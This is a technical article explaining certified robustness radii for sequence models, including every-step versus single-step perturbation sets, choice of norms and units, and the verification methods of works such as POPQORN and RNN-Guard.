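# Certified robustness radii for sequence models when every input step may be perturbed

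## What a certified radius is and how a sequence model uses its input

A sequence model is a neural network whose input is an ordered series of steps, such as the words of a sentence, slices of a recording, or successive readings from a sensor. Like other neural networks, it can change its prediction when someone alters the input by an amount too small to see or hear. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. A certified robustness radius is a number ε with a proof that, for one given input, no alteration of size up to ε changes the model's prediction. If the proof allows all steps of the sequence to change at once, each by up to ε, the number is an every-step radius.

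Suppose a classifier receives 100 successive vibration readings from a pump and outputs "healthy" or "worn". The sensor's maker promises an error of at most 0.02 units per reading, but all 100 readings may be off at once, some high and some low. The engineer who installs the classifier wants to know whether any combination of such errors could turn this particular "healthy" into "worn". There are too many combinations to try. Even if each reading could only be exactly 0.02 too high or too low, there would be 2^100 of them, about 10^30. An every-step radius of 0.02 or more for this window of readings guarantees that no combination within the sensor's error limit changes the output.

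Problems like this occur in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Collins Aerospace contributed to the annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. Three networks use a window of sensor measurements to estimate how much useful life an aircraft component has left. The robustness tests shift between 2 and 16 of the several hundred inputs, by 5% to 40%, so passing them requires less than an every-step guarantee. *Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input* (2022) concerns a robot that can sample only its immediate surroundings at each moment and has to classify from the readings it collects as it moves.

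### Norms, dual norms and the margin

Let the input have T steps, each a vector of d features (many papers call a step a frame). Write x_t for step t and δ_t for the change to it. In the pump example T is 100 and d is 1. When a step has several features, the size of δ_t has to become a single number, and a norm does this. The p-norm of a vector v is

‖v‖_p = (|v_1|^p + … + |v_d|^p)^(1/p).

The p-norm of a vector is the sum of its absolute entries for p = 1, its ordinary length for p = 2, and its largest absolute entry for p = ∞. All vectors within distance ε of x_t form a p-norm ball. With two features, the ball is a diamond for p = 1, a disc for p = 2 and a square for p = ∞. The square describes the case where each feature may be off by up to ε, independently of the others. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), illustrates the three shapes.

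The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of its strongest rival. As long as it stays positive, the prediction stands. Suppose for a moment that the margin is a linear function of one step with two features, that its weights are w = (3, −4), and that its present value is 1.4. How far can a change of norm ε push it down? Hölder's inequality gives the answer:

|w · δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

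The norm with index q is the dual norm, and for every size of δ there is a direction in which the two sides are equal. If the ∞-norm of δ is at most ε, q is 1 and the margin can fall by (3 + 4)ε = 7ε. Under the 2-norm it can fall by 5ε, and under the 1-norm by 4ε. The exact radius for the same classifier at the same input is therefore 0.2, 0.28 or 0.35, depending on the norm, so a radius means very little unless its norm is stated.

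Real models are not linear, but a bound on their steepness can replace the weights. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on this approach, starts from a constant L such that the vector of scores never changes by more than L times the change in the input. The margin divided by 2^(1/q) L is then a valid radius, and computing it takes a single run of the model. (The factor 2^(1/q) is the dual norm of the vector (1, −1), which appears because the margin is a difference of two scores.) However, multiplying the constants of the individual layers usually gives a value of L that is far too large, which shrinks the radius to almost nothing.

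### Why a failed attack is not a proof

A certificate must establish that the smallest margin over all inputs in the perturbation set is positive, which is an optimisation problem. An attack searches the set for an input with a negative margin. If it finds one, the exact radius is smaller than the change the attack needed. If it finds none, either no such input exists or the search missed it. Brau and colleagues recall that many defences looked solid until somebody tuned the attack better.

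A certificate works from the other side. It replaces the smallest margin by something easier to compute that is certainly no larger, and checks whether this is positive. So

certified radius ≤ exact radius ≤ size of the smallest successful attack.

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) measured both bounds in *POPQORN*, which they believed to be the first method with guarantees for recurrent networks. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits, fed in over 4, 7 or 14 steps, and allowed every step to change. They scored each attack by the largest change it made to any step, so the certified radius and the attack score bound the same quantity. The averages below are for networks with 32 hidden units under the ∞-norm, and the ratios come from dividing them.

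| Network | Steps | Certified radius | Attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.2561 | 13 |
| Plain recurrent | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.2424 | 19 |
| Plain recurrent | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.2891 | 35 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The exact radius could be anywhere in an interval whose upper end is 13 to 35 times its lower end. The interval widens with the number of steps, so either the proofs or the attacks lose precision on longer sequences. *POPQORN* also estimates the radius, without any guarantee, from how steeply the scores change near the input. For the plain recurrent networks, this estimate rises from 0.0831 at 4 steps to 0.0931 at 14. Most of the fall in the certified column is therefore probably due to lost precision in the proof rather than growing fragility of the network, though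 an unproven estimate cannot confirm this.

### Sound, complete and incomplete verification

A verifier is a program that takes a model, an input and a value of ε and tries to prove that the prediction holds throughout the perturbation set. It is sound if it never reports a proof when a counterexample exists. A sound verifier is also complete if it fails to find a proof only when a counterexample exists. Brau and colleagues also require a complete verifier to produce that counterexample. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown", in which case a counterexample may exist or the method may have been too coarse to find a proof.

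Complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units (which output the larger of zero and their input), so researchers don't expect any algorithm to be fast in every case. Li and colleagues add that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the exact radius. Sound but incomplete methods are the usual compromise for larger networks.

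Two small entries in the 2026 competition show the difference soundness makes. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, first runs an attack. If the attack fails, it computes limits on the outputs that hold for every permitted input. It reports a proof only if those limits establish the property, and otherwise returns "unknown". SobolBox samples many inputs, improves the most extreme ones by optimisation, and reports that the property holds if the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. But the true range may be wider, and the tool's own description calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". The scoring rules set out by Ladner and colleagues give 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, give none for "unknown", and deduct 150 for a wrong answer, which is about the right weighting for anyone who means to rely on a radius.

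Some methods are sound only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. One example is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote. The randomness comes from the method, not the input.

A verifier checks one value of ε at a time. To find a radius, Ko and colleagues search by bisection, raising ε when the proof succeeds and lowering it when the proof fails. The certified radius is the last ε for which the proof succeeded.

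### Certified accuracy

A certified radius applies to one input and guarantees that the classifier's prediction is stable, even if it is wrong. If the classifier labels a worn pump healthy by a wide margin, the certificate guarantees that it will keep making this mistake under every permitted perturbation. To evaluate a whole model, researchers fix ε and compute the certified accuracy, which is the share of test sequences that the model classifies correctly and for which they can prove stability at ε. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of sequences that are actually correct and stable at ε, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

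Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *RNN-Guard*, report both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for an LSTM with 32 hidden units that classifies film reviews. Each word enters as a vector of numbers, and every entry of every word's vector may change by up to 0.03 at once. After ordinary training, the network classified 75.24% of unaltered reviews correctly. Its accuracy was 44.70% under a gradient-guided attack, and its certified accuracy was 0.41%. For about 44% of the reviews, neither the attack nor the proof succeeded, so it is unknown whether the network is robust on them. The near-zero certified accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that such networks lack robustness, although Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that they do. When they trained the same architecture with the proof as part of the objective, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 73.94%, but certified accuracy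 rose to 65.29% and accuracy under attack to 67.61%. Because these two bounds are close, the certified accuracy is a good estimate of this network's robustness, whereas the 0.41% after ordinary training mostly reflects the limits of the proof method.

### The recurrence, unrolled

A plain recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a vector h_t that summarises what has arrived up to step t. It starts from h_0, usually zero, and updates the state by

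h_t = tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t−1} + b).

The matrix W_x brings in the new step, W_h brings forward the old state, b is a constant vector, and tanh squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. After the last step the network computes its class scores as W_o h_T + b_o. For two steps, starting from zero, the whole calculation is

h_1 = tanh(W_x x_1 + b)

h_2 = tanh(W_x x_2 + W_h tanh(W_x x_1 + b) + b)

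scores = W_o h_2 + b_o.

Unrolled like this, the network resembles an ordinary two-layer network, with two differences. It receives new input at every layer, whereas an ordinary network receives all its input at the first layer. It also uses the same W_x, W_h and b at every step, so training cannot make it less sensitive to step 1 by adjusting weights that act only on that step.

Inputs at different steps can affect the output by different amounts, even though every step uses the same weights. In a two-step sequence, a change to x_2 passes through W_x and one tanh before the readout, while a change to x_1 passes through W_x, a tanh, W_h and a second tanh. In a sequence of T steps, a change to x_1 passes through W_h once at each later step, or T − 1 times in all. A small change δ_1 to x_1 changes h_2 by roughly D_2 W_h D_1 W_x δ_1, and a small change δ_2 to x_2 changes it by roughly D_2 W_x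 δ_2, where D_t is the diagonal matrix of tanh slopes at step t.

For example, a network might have one feature and one hidden unit, with W_x = 1, b = 0, and inputs 0.2 and then 0.1. If W_h is 1.5, raising the first input by 0.1 moves the final state by 0.114, while raising the second by 0.1 moves it by 0.082. If W_h is 0.5, the second input has the larger effect, 0.094 compared with 0.045 for the first. Whether an early disturbance grows or fades therefore depends on the recurrent weights and on how flat tanh is at the states the network passes through. Disturbances at different steps also interact, so proving robustness to each one separately does not prove robustness to all of them together. With W_h at 1.5, raising both inputs by 0.1 moves the final state by 0.186, slightly less than the sum of the separate effects, because the first change pushes the second step onto a flatter part of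 the tanh curve.

### Gates, attention and state-space models

The LSTM (long short-term memory) network adds a second state, the cell state c_t, and controls it with gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current step and the previous hidden state. With a forget gate f_t, an input gate i_t, an output gate o_t and a vector g_t of proposed new content, the update is

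c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t and h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If a forget gate stays near 1 and the matching input gate near 0, that entry of the cell state survives many steps almost unchanged. For a certificate the awkward part is the products, since an altered input moves both factors at once. The GRU (gated recurrent unit), a related design without a separate cell state, has the same difficulty.

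A model that must remember early inputs can still be certified. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) includes a toy task in which an LSTM must remember the first word of a sequence and decide whether it equals the last, while an adversary may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. After training for certified robustness, the LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. However, the sequences were only 3 to 10 words long, and the adversary could not change the first or last word.

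Attention, the central mechanism of transformer models, compares each step directly with every step in the sequence instead of passing a state from one step to the next. For each step, it computes similarity scores, turns them into weights that add up to one (the softmax function), and returns a weighted average of the steps' transformed vectors. With the steps as the rows of a matrix X, one layer computes softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d) X W_V, and the same three weight matrices act on every step. A change to an early step affects the output at a late step directly, and it also changes the weights on all the other steps. Because the scores multiply the input by itself, no finite L limits the layer's sensitivity over all possible inputs, as Brau and colleagues explain. A certificate for standard attention therefore has to use limits that hold only near the given sequence.

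State-space models keep the recurrence but make it linear, with h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t and a readout C h_t. Unrolling the recurrence gives a sum in which step t contributes A^(T−t) B x_t to the final state h_T. Within one layer, a perturbation δ_t at step t therefore changes h_T by exactly A^(T−t) B δ_t, and the effects of perturbations at different steps add. Practical models stack several of these layers with nonlinear functions between them. Some, such as Mamba, also make A and B depend on the current input, so the update multiplies quantities that can both change when the input is perturbed, as in the LSTM.

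## Stating which steps may change, by how much and in what units

In the pump example, the sensor's error limit of 0.02 units per reading determined the perturbation set in advance. Usually, the person who wants the certificate has to choose the set, deciding which steps may change, how to measure a change and in what units, and which property of the output must stay the same. A proof can be correct even if the set is unsuitable, and nobody can detect the mismatch from ε alone.

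### One step, several steps or all of them

Let P_k be the set of sequences that differ from the original in at most k steps, by at most ε in each. P_1 allows one changed step at any position. P_T lets all T steps change at once, and is the product of T balls, one around each original step x_t. Zhang and colleagues define these two sets and prove that P_1 lies strictly inside P_T.

Every sequence in P_1 also belongs to P_T, because its changed step lies within ε of the original and every other step lies at distance 0. The two sets differ whenever T is at least 2 and ε is positive, because P_T then includes sequences with two changed steps and P_1 does not. The same reasoning gives the chain P_1 ⊂ P_2 ⊂ … ⊂ P_T. If the prediction stays the same throughout P_T, it also stays the same for any smaller number of changed steps at the same ε.

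A proof for P_1 does not imply one for P_T. Zhang and colleagues argue only that a proof for P_1 leaves the rest of P_T unexamined, so failures may exist there, but a simple example contains one. Suppose the pump classifier outputs "healthy" as long as the average of its 100 readings stays below a threshold, and the average is now 0.01 below it. If one reading is 0.02 too high, the average rises by 0.0002 and the output is still "healthy". If all 100 are 0.02 too high, the average rises by 0.02 and the output becomes "worn". The output stays "healthy" with 49 such errors but not with 51.

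P_T is also much larger. If each reading can be right, 0.02 too low or 0.02 too high, P_1 contains 201 sequences and P_T contains 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47. Zhang and colleagues use a rough count of this kind to explain why earlier certified training methods, which they describe as aimed at single-step changes, did badly in their tests. On the film reviews, again with a limit of 0.03 per vector entry, a plain recurrent network with 32 hidden units had 26.46% accuracy under attack after ordinary training, but 4.45% and 1.69% after training with two of these earlier methods. Training against changes to one word may have made the network less robust to changes spread over all words. The comparison doesn't include the networks' robustness to a single changed word, so it cannot show that they were robust to that kind of change but not to changes across all words.

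Values of k between 1 and T suit a system in which a few sensors or packets may be faulty. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose 10 steps out of 100, so a verifier cannot check them one at a time. It can instead use P_T, which is safe but may be far too cautious, or bound all the choices together, which is easy once it has a linear lower bound on the margin.

Ko and colleagues use both extremes in *POPQORN*. They set equal limits on all steps because this resembles camera noise. They also measure how hard it is to change the output through one word, because an alteration to text is hard to notice if it changes few words. For an LSTM that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, they computed a single-step radius for each word. The three words with the smallest radii included "name" in a question that the network classified as asking for an entity, and "mountain" in one about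 a location. These radii are a useful guide to what the network relies on, but they don't cover changes to two words.

Zhang and colleagues object that practical attacks on text, such as DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack, usually keep changing words until the output flips. This is a good argument for letting more than one word change, but a weaker one for the norm balls that both papers place around word vectors. An attacker who replaces a word also replaces its vector with the new word's. The LSTMs in *RNN-Guard* take 50 numbers per word as input, and few pairs of different words are likely to agree to within 0.03 in all 50. The balls therefore probably exclude most real substitutions, however many words may change. A finite list of permitted replacements at each position, as in the 2019 work on word substitutions, describes this attacker better.

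### Which work first covered all steps

Zhang and colleagues present RNN-Guard as the first certified defence against attacks on several steps at once. They write that the earlier certificates for recurrent networks, POPQORN and a verifier called Cert-RNN, considered attacks on one step. For *POPQORN* this is only half right. The derivation there places every step in its own ball of radius ε, and the resulting upper bound on a class score contains the term

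ε ‖Λ_1 W_x‖_q + ε ‖Λ_2 W_x‖_q + … + ε ‖Λ_T W_x‖_q,

where the row vector Λ_t W_x holds the coefficients of step t in a linear upper bound on the score. Every step contributes. The first experiment, on images of digits, uses this bound with all steps free, and a footnote explains that the safe region is distributed across the frames. Only the other two experiments, on pen strokes and on questions, hold all steps but one fixed.

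The same reading of POPQORN appears earlier, in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020). That paper compares its verifier, PROVER, with POPQORN on digit images one step at a time, to follow POPQORN's set-up closely. It then calls it more natural to let an adversary alter the whole input, and certifies several LSTMs with every step free to change by up to 0.01. Every-step certificates for recurrent networks therefore existed in 2019 and 2020, before *RNN-Guard* appeared in 2023.

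Zhang and colleagues also claim the first certified training method against changes to several steps. This claim is better supported, but only for norm balls, because the 2019 work on word substitutions had already trained an LSTM against replacements at many positions at once. The same program can compute both every-step and single-step radii, so it helps to check the experiment behind a radius.

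### Combining the changes at different steps

A norm gives the size of the change at one step. A perturbation set also needs a rule for combining the sizes at different steps. The every-step radius puts the same limit on the size at each step. The table compares this rule with alternatives for a margin that is linear in the input, with weights w_t at step t. The last column follows from Hölder's inequality at each step.

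| Rule | Permitted changes | Largest fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Same limit at every step | ‖δ_t‖_p ≤ ε for all t | ε times the sum of all ‖w_t‖_q |
| Same limit, at most k steps | ‖δ_t‖_p ≤ ε, at most k of them nonzero | ε times the sum of the k largest ‖w_t‖_q |
| Separate limit for each step | ‖δ_t‖_p ≤ ε_t for all t | sum of all ε_t ‖w_t‖_q |
| Total budget | sum of all ‖δ_t‖_p ≤ B | B times the largest ‖w_t‖_q |

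If three steps have ‖w_t‖_q equal to 1, 2 and 5, perturbations of up to 0.1 at every step can lower the margin by at most 0.8. A total budget of 0.3 allows the same summed change but can lower the margin by as much as 1.5, because an attacker can apply the whole change to the last step. A budget suits an attacker with limited power or effort. It is the wrong rule for sensor tolerances, because an error in one reading doesn't reduce the error allowed in the next.

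Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, set one budget for the whole video, measured by a single norm over its sequence of optical flows. An optical flow is the apparent motion of each pixel from one frame to the next. For a video of a hammer throw, they report that changes up to a 2-norm of 52.95 are safe, and they found a misclassified video at 5,670.31. Counting one value per pixel, a budget of 52.95 permits a change of about 0.24 at every pixel of one 224 × 224 flow, or of almost 53 at a single pixel, with no change anywhere else.

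Bounds like POPQORN's can handle a separate limit for each step with little extra work. Each ε in the sum above becomes ε_t, and setting all but one of them to zero gives a single-step radius. Features can also have their own limits. With several limits there is no single ε to report, but one can instead search for the largest factor s such that the proof succeeds when every change is at most s·ε_{t,i}, where ε_{t,i} is the tolerance of feature i at step t. If s is at least 1, the certificate covers the tolerances.

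### Units

Engineers commonly standardise each feature before passing it to the network, by subtracting its mean μ in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation σ. A change of ε in the standardised value (x − μ)/σ is a change of σε in the raw reading, so the same ε corresponds to a different physical error in each sensor. Suppose the pump also has a thermometer, and the engineer obtains an every-step radius of 0.1 under the ∞-norm after standardisation.

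| Sensor | σ | ε = 0.1 in physical units | Maker's error limit | ε needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 0.4 units | 0.04 units | 0.02 units | 0.05 |
| Temperature | 15 °C | 1.5 °C | 2 °C | 0.133 |

The radius is twice what the vibration sensor needs but too small for the thermometer. To cover both sensors with one number, the engineer needs a radius of about 0.133, which allows vibration errors of 0.053 units, nearly three times the real limit. The proof could fail solely because of these larger vibration errors. Separate limits of 0.05 for vibration and 0.133 for temperature avoid this problem. The same question arises in published work. Ryou and colleagues certify a classifier of human movement whose steps contain both accelerations and angular velocities, and their perturbation set applies one ε to every entry.

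Some pipelines compute μ and σ from the window being classified. One altered reading then changes every standardised value in the window, so separate balls around the standardised steps no longer describe sensor errors. The perturbation set should therefore apply to the raw readings, and the proof should include standardisation as its first operation.

Ryou and colleagues take this approach for speech. They let every sample of the recorded waveform change by up to ε, and state ε in decibels relative to the loudest sample:

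level = 20 log₁₀(max |δ_i| / max |s_i|),

where s_i is sample i of the recording and δ_i the change to it. At −70 dB the largest permitted change is about 0.03% of the peak. They tested a classifier of spoken digits between −90 and −70 dB, and a classifier of single-word commands at levels that include −110 and −100 dB. For comparison, rounding a recording to 16 bits introduces errors of up to about −96 dB relative to full volume. At −100 and −110 dB the certificates therefore cover changes smaller than the rounding error of an ordinary digital recording.

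A relative unit also allows a larger physical perturbation ε in a loud recording than in a quiet one, which makes sense if the attacker hides noise behind speech. A microphone's electrical noise doesn't grow with the speaker's voice, so an absolute limit describes it better. Within one recording, samples in a pause get the same allowance as those in the loudest vowel, although a listener would notice the noise more easily in the pause.

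For the spoken digits, the pipeline cuts the waveform into slices of 256 samples before it reaches the network. The slices start every 200 samples, so neighbouring slices share 56. The pipeline then computes the logarithm of the energy in 10 frequency bands for each slice, and each slice becomes one input step. Putting a ball around each step instead of each sample would define a different set of perturbations. It would include some that no sound could produce, because a sample shared by two slices could take a different value in each.

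Taking logarithms also makes the effect of interference depend on how loud the band is. If a band has amplitude 0.1, interference of amplitude 0.001 can raise its log energy by 2 ln(1.01), or about 0.02. In a quiet band with amplitude 0.002, the same interference can raise it by 2 ln(1.5), or about 0.81. A uniform ε on log energies is therefore either too small for the quiet bands or far too large for the loud ones. Log energies bounded separately also lose the connections between features. When Ryou and colleagues replaced their linear bounds for the squaring and logarithm operations with plain intervals, which lose these connections, the share of spoken digits they could certify fell from 86% to 61% at −90 dB, and from 70% to 20% at −80 dB.

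The unit also determines which changes count as small. Wu and Kwiatkowska chose optical flow because it captures movement between frames, and they observed that brightening a frame hardly affects its flow. But viewers notice the brightening, and the network they tested extracts features from the frames themselves. A safe radius in flow space therefore concerns videos made by applying an altered flow to the original frames, and should not be taken to cover every video with nearly the same flow.

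For brightness changes, they measured the distance in pixel values instead and report a safe 2-norm of 548.68. This is not comparable with the 52.95 for flow, because the two numbers measure different things. Spread evenly over one frame of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, 548.68 amounts to a change of 1.4 per value, which hardly anyone would see on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

A change of coordinates can turn a perturbation of one step into a perturbation of many. In the pen-stroke experiment in *POPQORN*, each step records how far the pen has moved since the previous point. Changing one of these displacements shifts the position at that step and all later positions by the same amount.

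### What has to stay the same

For a classifier, the certified property is usually that the final label does not change. Ko and colleagues compute a separate radius for each rival class and take the smallest. If only one mistake matters, such as classifying a worn pump as healthy, an engineer can use the radius for that mistake instead. In a system with many classes, it may be much larger than the smallest radius.

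Ko and colleagues limited POPQORN to classifiers because it is not obvious what counts as a mistake in other tasks. Once someone defines a mistake, the same kind of bounds often work, since they enclose every output that the permitted inputs can produce. For example, if a network's estimate of a component's remaining useful life in days has to stay between a and b, it is enough to prove a lower bound of at least a and an upper bound of at most b on the output. The radius depends on the width of this band, so a report has to give both. If an underestimate only leads to an early service, the engineer can drop the lower limit a and may get a larger radius.

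A forecast over several future steps has to stay within its band at every step. Some models feed each forecast back in as input for the next, so the bounds on early forecasts become part of the perturbation set for later ones, along with the errors in the measured data. The proof therefore gets harder as the horizon grows.

Other models output a label at every step, such as the current condition of a machine. The radius within which all labels stay the same is the smallest of the T individual radii. Near the moment when the condition changes, two labels often have almost equal scores, and one such step can bring the radius for the whole sequence close to zero. It may be more useful to limit how many labels can change. If 95 of 100 labels each have a certified radius of at least ε, then at most 5 labels can change under any permitted perturbation.

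An alarm might have to sound within five steps of a fault. This requirement can hold even if no individual label has a certificate, because a disturbance that suppresses the alarm at one step may be unable to suppress it at the next. To prove that the requirement holds, a verifier has to consider the labels together.

### Padding, missing samples and unequal lengths

Software that processes many sequences at once usually pads the shorter ones, often with zeros, until all have the same length. No sensor produced these extra steps, so their perturbation limit should be zero. If a window has 60 readings and 40 steps of padding, a verifier that lets all 100 steps change covers unnecessary perturbations and returns a smaller radius than it needs to.

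Leaving the padding out of the proof can be a worse mistake. Unless a recurrent network skips padded steps, it keeps updating its hidden state through them, so it classifies a 60-step input padded to 100 steps from the state at step 100. A certificate for the state at step 60 would not apply to that prediction, so the proof has to include the padded steps, with their values fixed.

The same every-step ε allows a larger total perturbation in a long sequence than in a short one, because more steps can change. The spoken digits that Ryou and colleagues certified averaged 14.7 steps, so the share certified at a given perturbation level combines recordings of different lengths. A breakdown by length would show whether most failures are long recordings.

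The effect of a missing sample depends on how the receiver handles the gap. If the receiver fills it with zero or repeats the last reading, one step changes by the difference between the filled value and the true one, which can easily be many times the sensor's tolerance. If the receiver closes the gap instead, every later reading moves forward by one place and the sequence has T − 1 steps. P_T contains only sequences of T steps, so it excludes this one for every ε.

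A window has finitely many possible patterns of loss. With 100 readings, there are 100 ways to lose one and 4,950 ways to lose two. If the rule for filling gaps is known, each case gives a definite sequence, and the engineer can compute a separate every-step certificate around each sequence to cover noise in the remaining readings. The number of cases soon makes this impractical beyond one or two losses.

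### Matching the set to the disturbance

The table compares common disturbances with the every-step set P_T. In the formulas, each step has one feature and c is an unknown constant of size at most ε.

| Disturbance | Change at step t | Fit of P_T |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensor errors with a hard limit ε | anything up to ε | Exact |
| Constant offset | c | Covers it, too cautiously |
| Steady drift | c(t − 1)/(T − 1) | Covers it, too cautiously |
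| One corrupted reading | large at one step, zero elsewhere | Misses it if the error exceeds ε |
| Attacker on the channel | anything up to the attacker's limit | Exact if that limit is ε |
| Dropped samples, time shifts and warps | depends on neighbouring readings | Misses them if a change exceeds ε or the length changes |

The hard limit in the first row is essential because random noise often follows a normal distribution, which has no largest value. If 100 readings have independent normal errors, the chance that all of them stay within three standard deviations is only 76%. For four standard deviations it is 99.4%. If an engineer sets ε from the spread of a single reading, long windows will therefore often contain a reading outside the set.

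How conservative P_T is for offsets and drift depends on the model. With one feature per step and a linear margin, independent errors can lower the margin by ε(|w_1| + … + |w_T|), whereas an offset can lower it by only ε|w_1 + … + w_T|, because positive and negative weights cancel. Suppose a pump classifier outputs "worn" if the last reading exceeds the first by more than a threshold, and the current rise is 0.03 below that threshold. With ε = 0.02, independent errors can increase the apparent rise by 0.04 and change the output. A drift from 0 at the first step to 0.02 at the last increases it by only 0.02, which does not change the output. A constant offset of any size has no effect. The every-step radius of this classifier is 0.015, which would be badly misleading for a sensor whose only fault is an offset.

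The remedy is to write the offset into the perturbation set as one unknown c added to every reading. The set then has one dimension instead of 100, and a verifier can cut the range of c into small pieces and bound the model's output tightly on each. If the sensor is also noisy, the change at step t becomes c + n_t, with separate limits for the offset c and the noise n_t. The brightness test by Wu and Kwiatkowska uses the same idea for video. It brightens all pixels of a frame by the same amount, so the set has far fewer dimensions than the video has pixels.

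P_1 with a large limit is the better set for one corrupted reading. To also allow for ordinary noise, the engineer can give one step the large limit and all others the small one, and repeat the proof for each possible position of the faulty step, which takes 100 proofs for a window of 100 readings.

An attacker who controls the channel between sensor and model can choose all changes jointly, and P_T includes every such choice within the limit ε. The altered sequence lies in P_T whether the attacker knows the whole sequence in advance or sees each reading only as it arrives. (Attackers who can react to the noise in randomized smoothing need a separate argument.) However, an attacker who controls the channel need not stay within ε. The limit has to come from elsewhere, such as a filter that rejects implausible readings or the attacker's wish to remain unnoticed. Distance is a poor measure of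 what people notice, though. Wu and Kwiatkowska point out that, at equal distance, changes such as brightening or covering part of the camera are much more visible than the perturbations their search produces.

Timing errors are the clearest example of a small physical disturbance that is large in every norm used here. Suppose a sinusoidal vibration signal ranges from −1 to 1 and repeats every 20 steps. If its clock is one step late, individual readings change by up to 0.31, so an every-step radius of 0.02 covers a delay of only about 0.06 steps. Warping, where the signal runs alternately too fast and too slow, has the same effect, but the delay varies along the sequence. Certificates against such errors need a distance that allows readings to move in time. They come up again with randomized smoothing.

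## How the every-step radius compares with the radius of a single input vector

Researchers developed most certification methods for classifiers that take one input vector. Concatenating the T steps of a sequence, each with d numbers, gives a single vector of Td numbers. A method for single vectors then yields a whole-sequence radius R, which limits the norm of the change to this long vector rather than the change at each step.

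Suppose such a method certifies the pump classifier's 100 readings with R = 0.15 under the 2-norm, and the sensor has an error limit of 0.02. The certificate covers an error of 0.02 in any one reading, but not in all 100 at once, because the change to the long vector then has a 2-norm of √(100 × 0.02²) = 0.2.

### The every-step set lies between two balls

Write δ for the change to the long vector, made up of the changes δ_1, …, δ_T at the individual steps. For finite p, the p-norm adds the p-th powers of all Td entries, and one can group them by step:

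‖δ‖_p^p = ‖δ_1‖_p^p + … + ‖δ_T‖_p^p.

If ‖δ‖_p is at most ε, the sum on the right is at most ε^p. Its terms are nonnegative, so each is at most ε^p, and every ‖δ_t‖_p is at most ε. The whole-sequence ball of radius ε therefore lies inside the every-step set with limit ε.

Conversely, if every ‖δ_t‖_p is at most ε, the sum is at most Tε^p, so ‖δ‖_p is at most T^(1/p) ε. The every-step set with limit ε therefore lies inside the whole-sequence ball of radius T^(1/p) ε. For p = ∞, ‖δ‖_∞ is the largest of the ‖δ_t‖_∞, so the every-step set with limit ε equals the whole-sequence ball of radius ε.

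The inner ball cannot be made larger, nor the outer ball smaller. A change at a single step has a whole-sequence norm equal to its size, so a larger inner ball would contain single-step changes larger than ε, which are outside the every-step set. A change of size ε at every step has norm exactly T^(1/p) ε, so a smaller outer ball would exclude it. For 100 steps, the factor T^(1/p) is 100 under the 1-norm, 10 under the 2-norm and 1 under the ∞-norm.

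With two steps of one feature each and p = 2, the every-step set is a square with sides of length 2ε. The inner ball is the disc that touches its sides, and the outer ball is the disc through its corners. To illustrate attacks on several steps, Zhang and colleagues draw the permitted region for two steps as a circle. By their definition, it should be a square if each step has one feature. The circle leaves out the corners, where both steps change by the full ε.

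The inclusions put the exact radii in order. Let ε* be the exact every-step radius, R the exact whole-sequence radius and r_t the exact single-step radius of step t. Then

R / T^(1/p) ≤ ε* ≤ R ≤ smallest r_t.

The left inequality holds because the every-step set with limit R / T^(1/p) fits inside the ball of radius R, where the prediction is stable. The middle inequality holds because the every-step set with limit ε* contains the ball of radius ε*. The right one holds because a change to step t alone has the same norm when viewed as a change to the long vector, so r_t is at least R.

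If 0.15 is the exact whole-sequence radius for the pump readings, the exact every-step radius is between 0.015 and 0.15. The sensor's limit of 0.02 is inside this range, so R alone is not enough to tell whether the classifier tolerates the sensor's errors.

### Certified values can appear out of order

Two certification methods can fall short of the exact radius by different amounts. For the same network and input, one method might certify a whole-sequence radius of 0.05 and another an every-step radius of 0.08. The exact every-step radius can never exceed the exact whole-sequence radius, but these two certificates don't contradict each other. The every-step certificate also proves a whole-sequence radius of at least 0.08, which replaces the weaker bound of 0.05.

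The table lists what a proven radius a implies for the other radii.

| Proven | Whole-sequence radius | Every-step radius | Single-step radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-sequence radius a | at least a | at least a / T^(1/p) | all at least a |
| Every-step radius a | at least a | at least a | all at least a |
| Single-step radius a at one step | nothing | nothing | at least a at that step only |

A successful attack gives upper bounds instead. If it changes only one step, by an amount a, then ε*, R and that step's radius are all at most a. If it changes every step by at most a, then ε* is at most a and R is at most T^(1/p) a. A single-step certificate gives no upper bound on the every-step radius, which may exceed the certified radius at that step because the proof for that step may have been loose.

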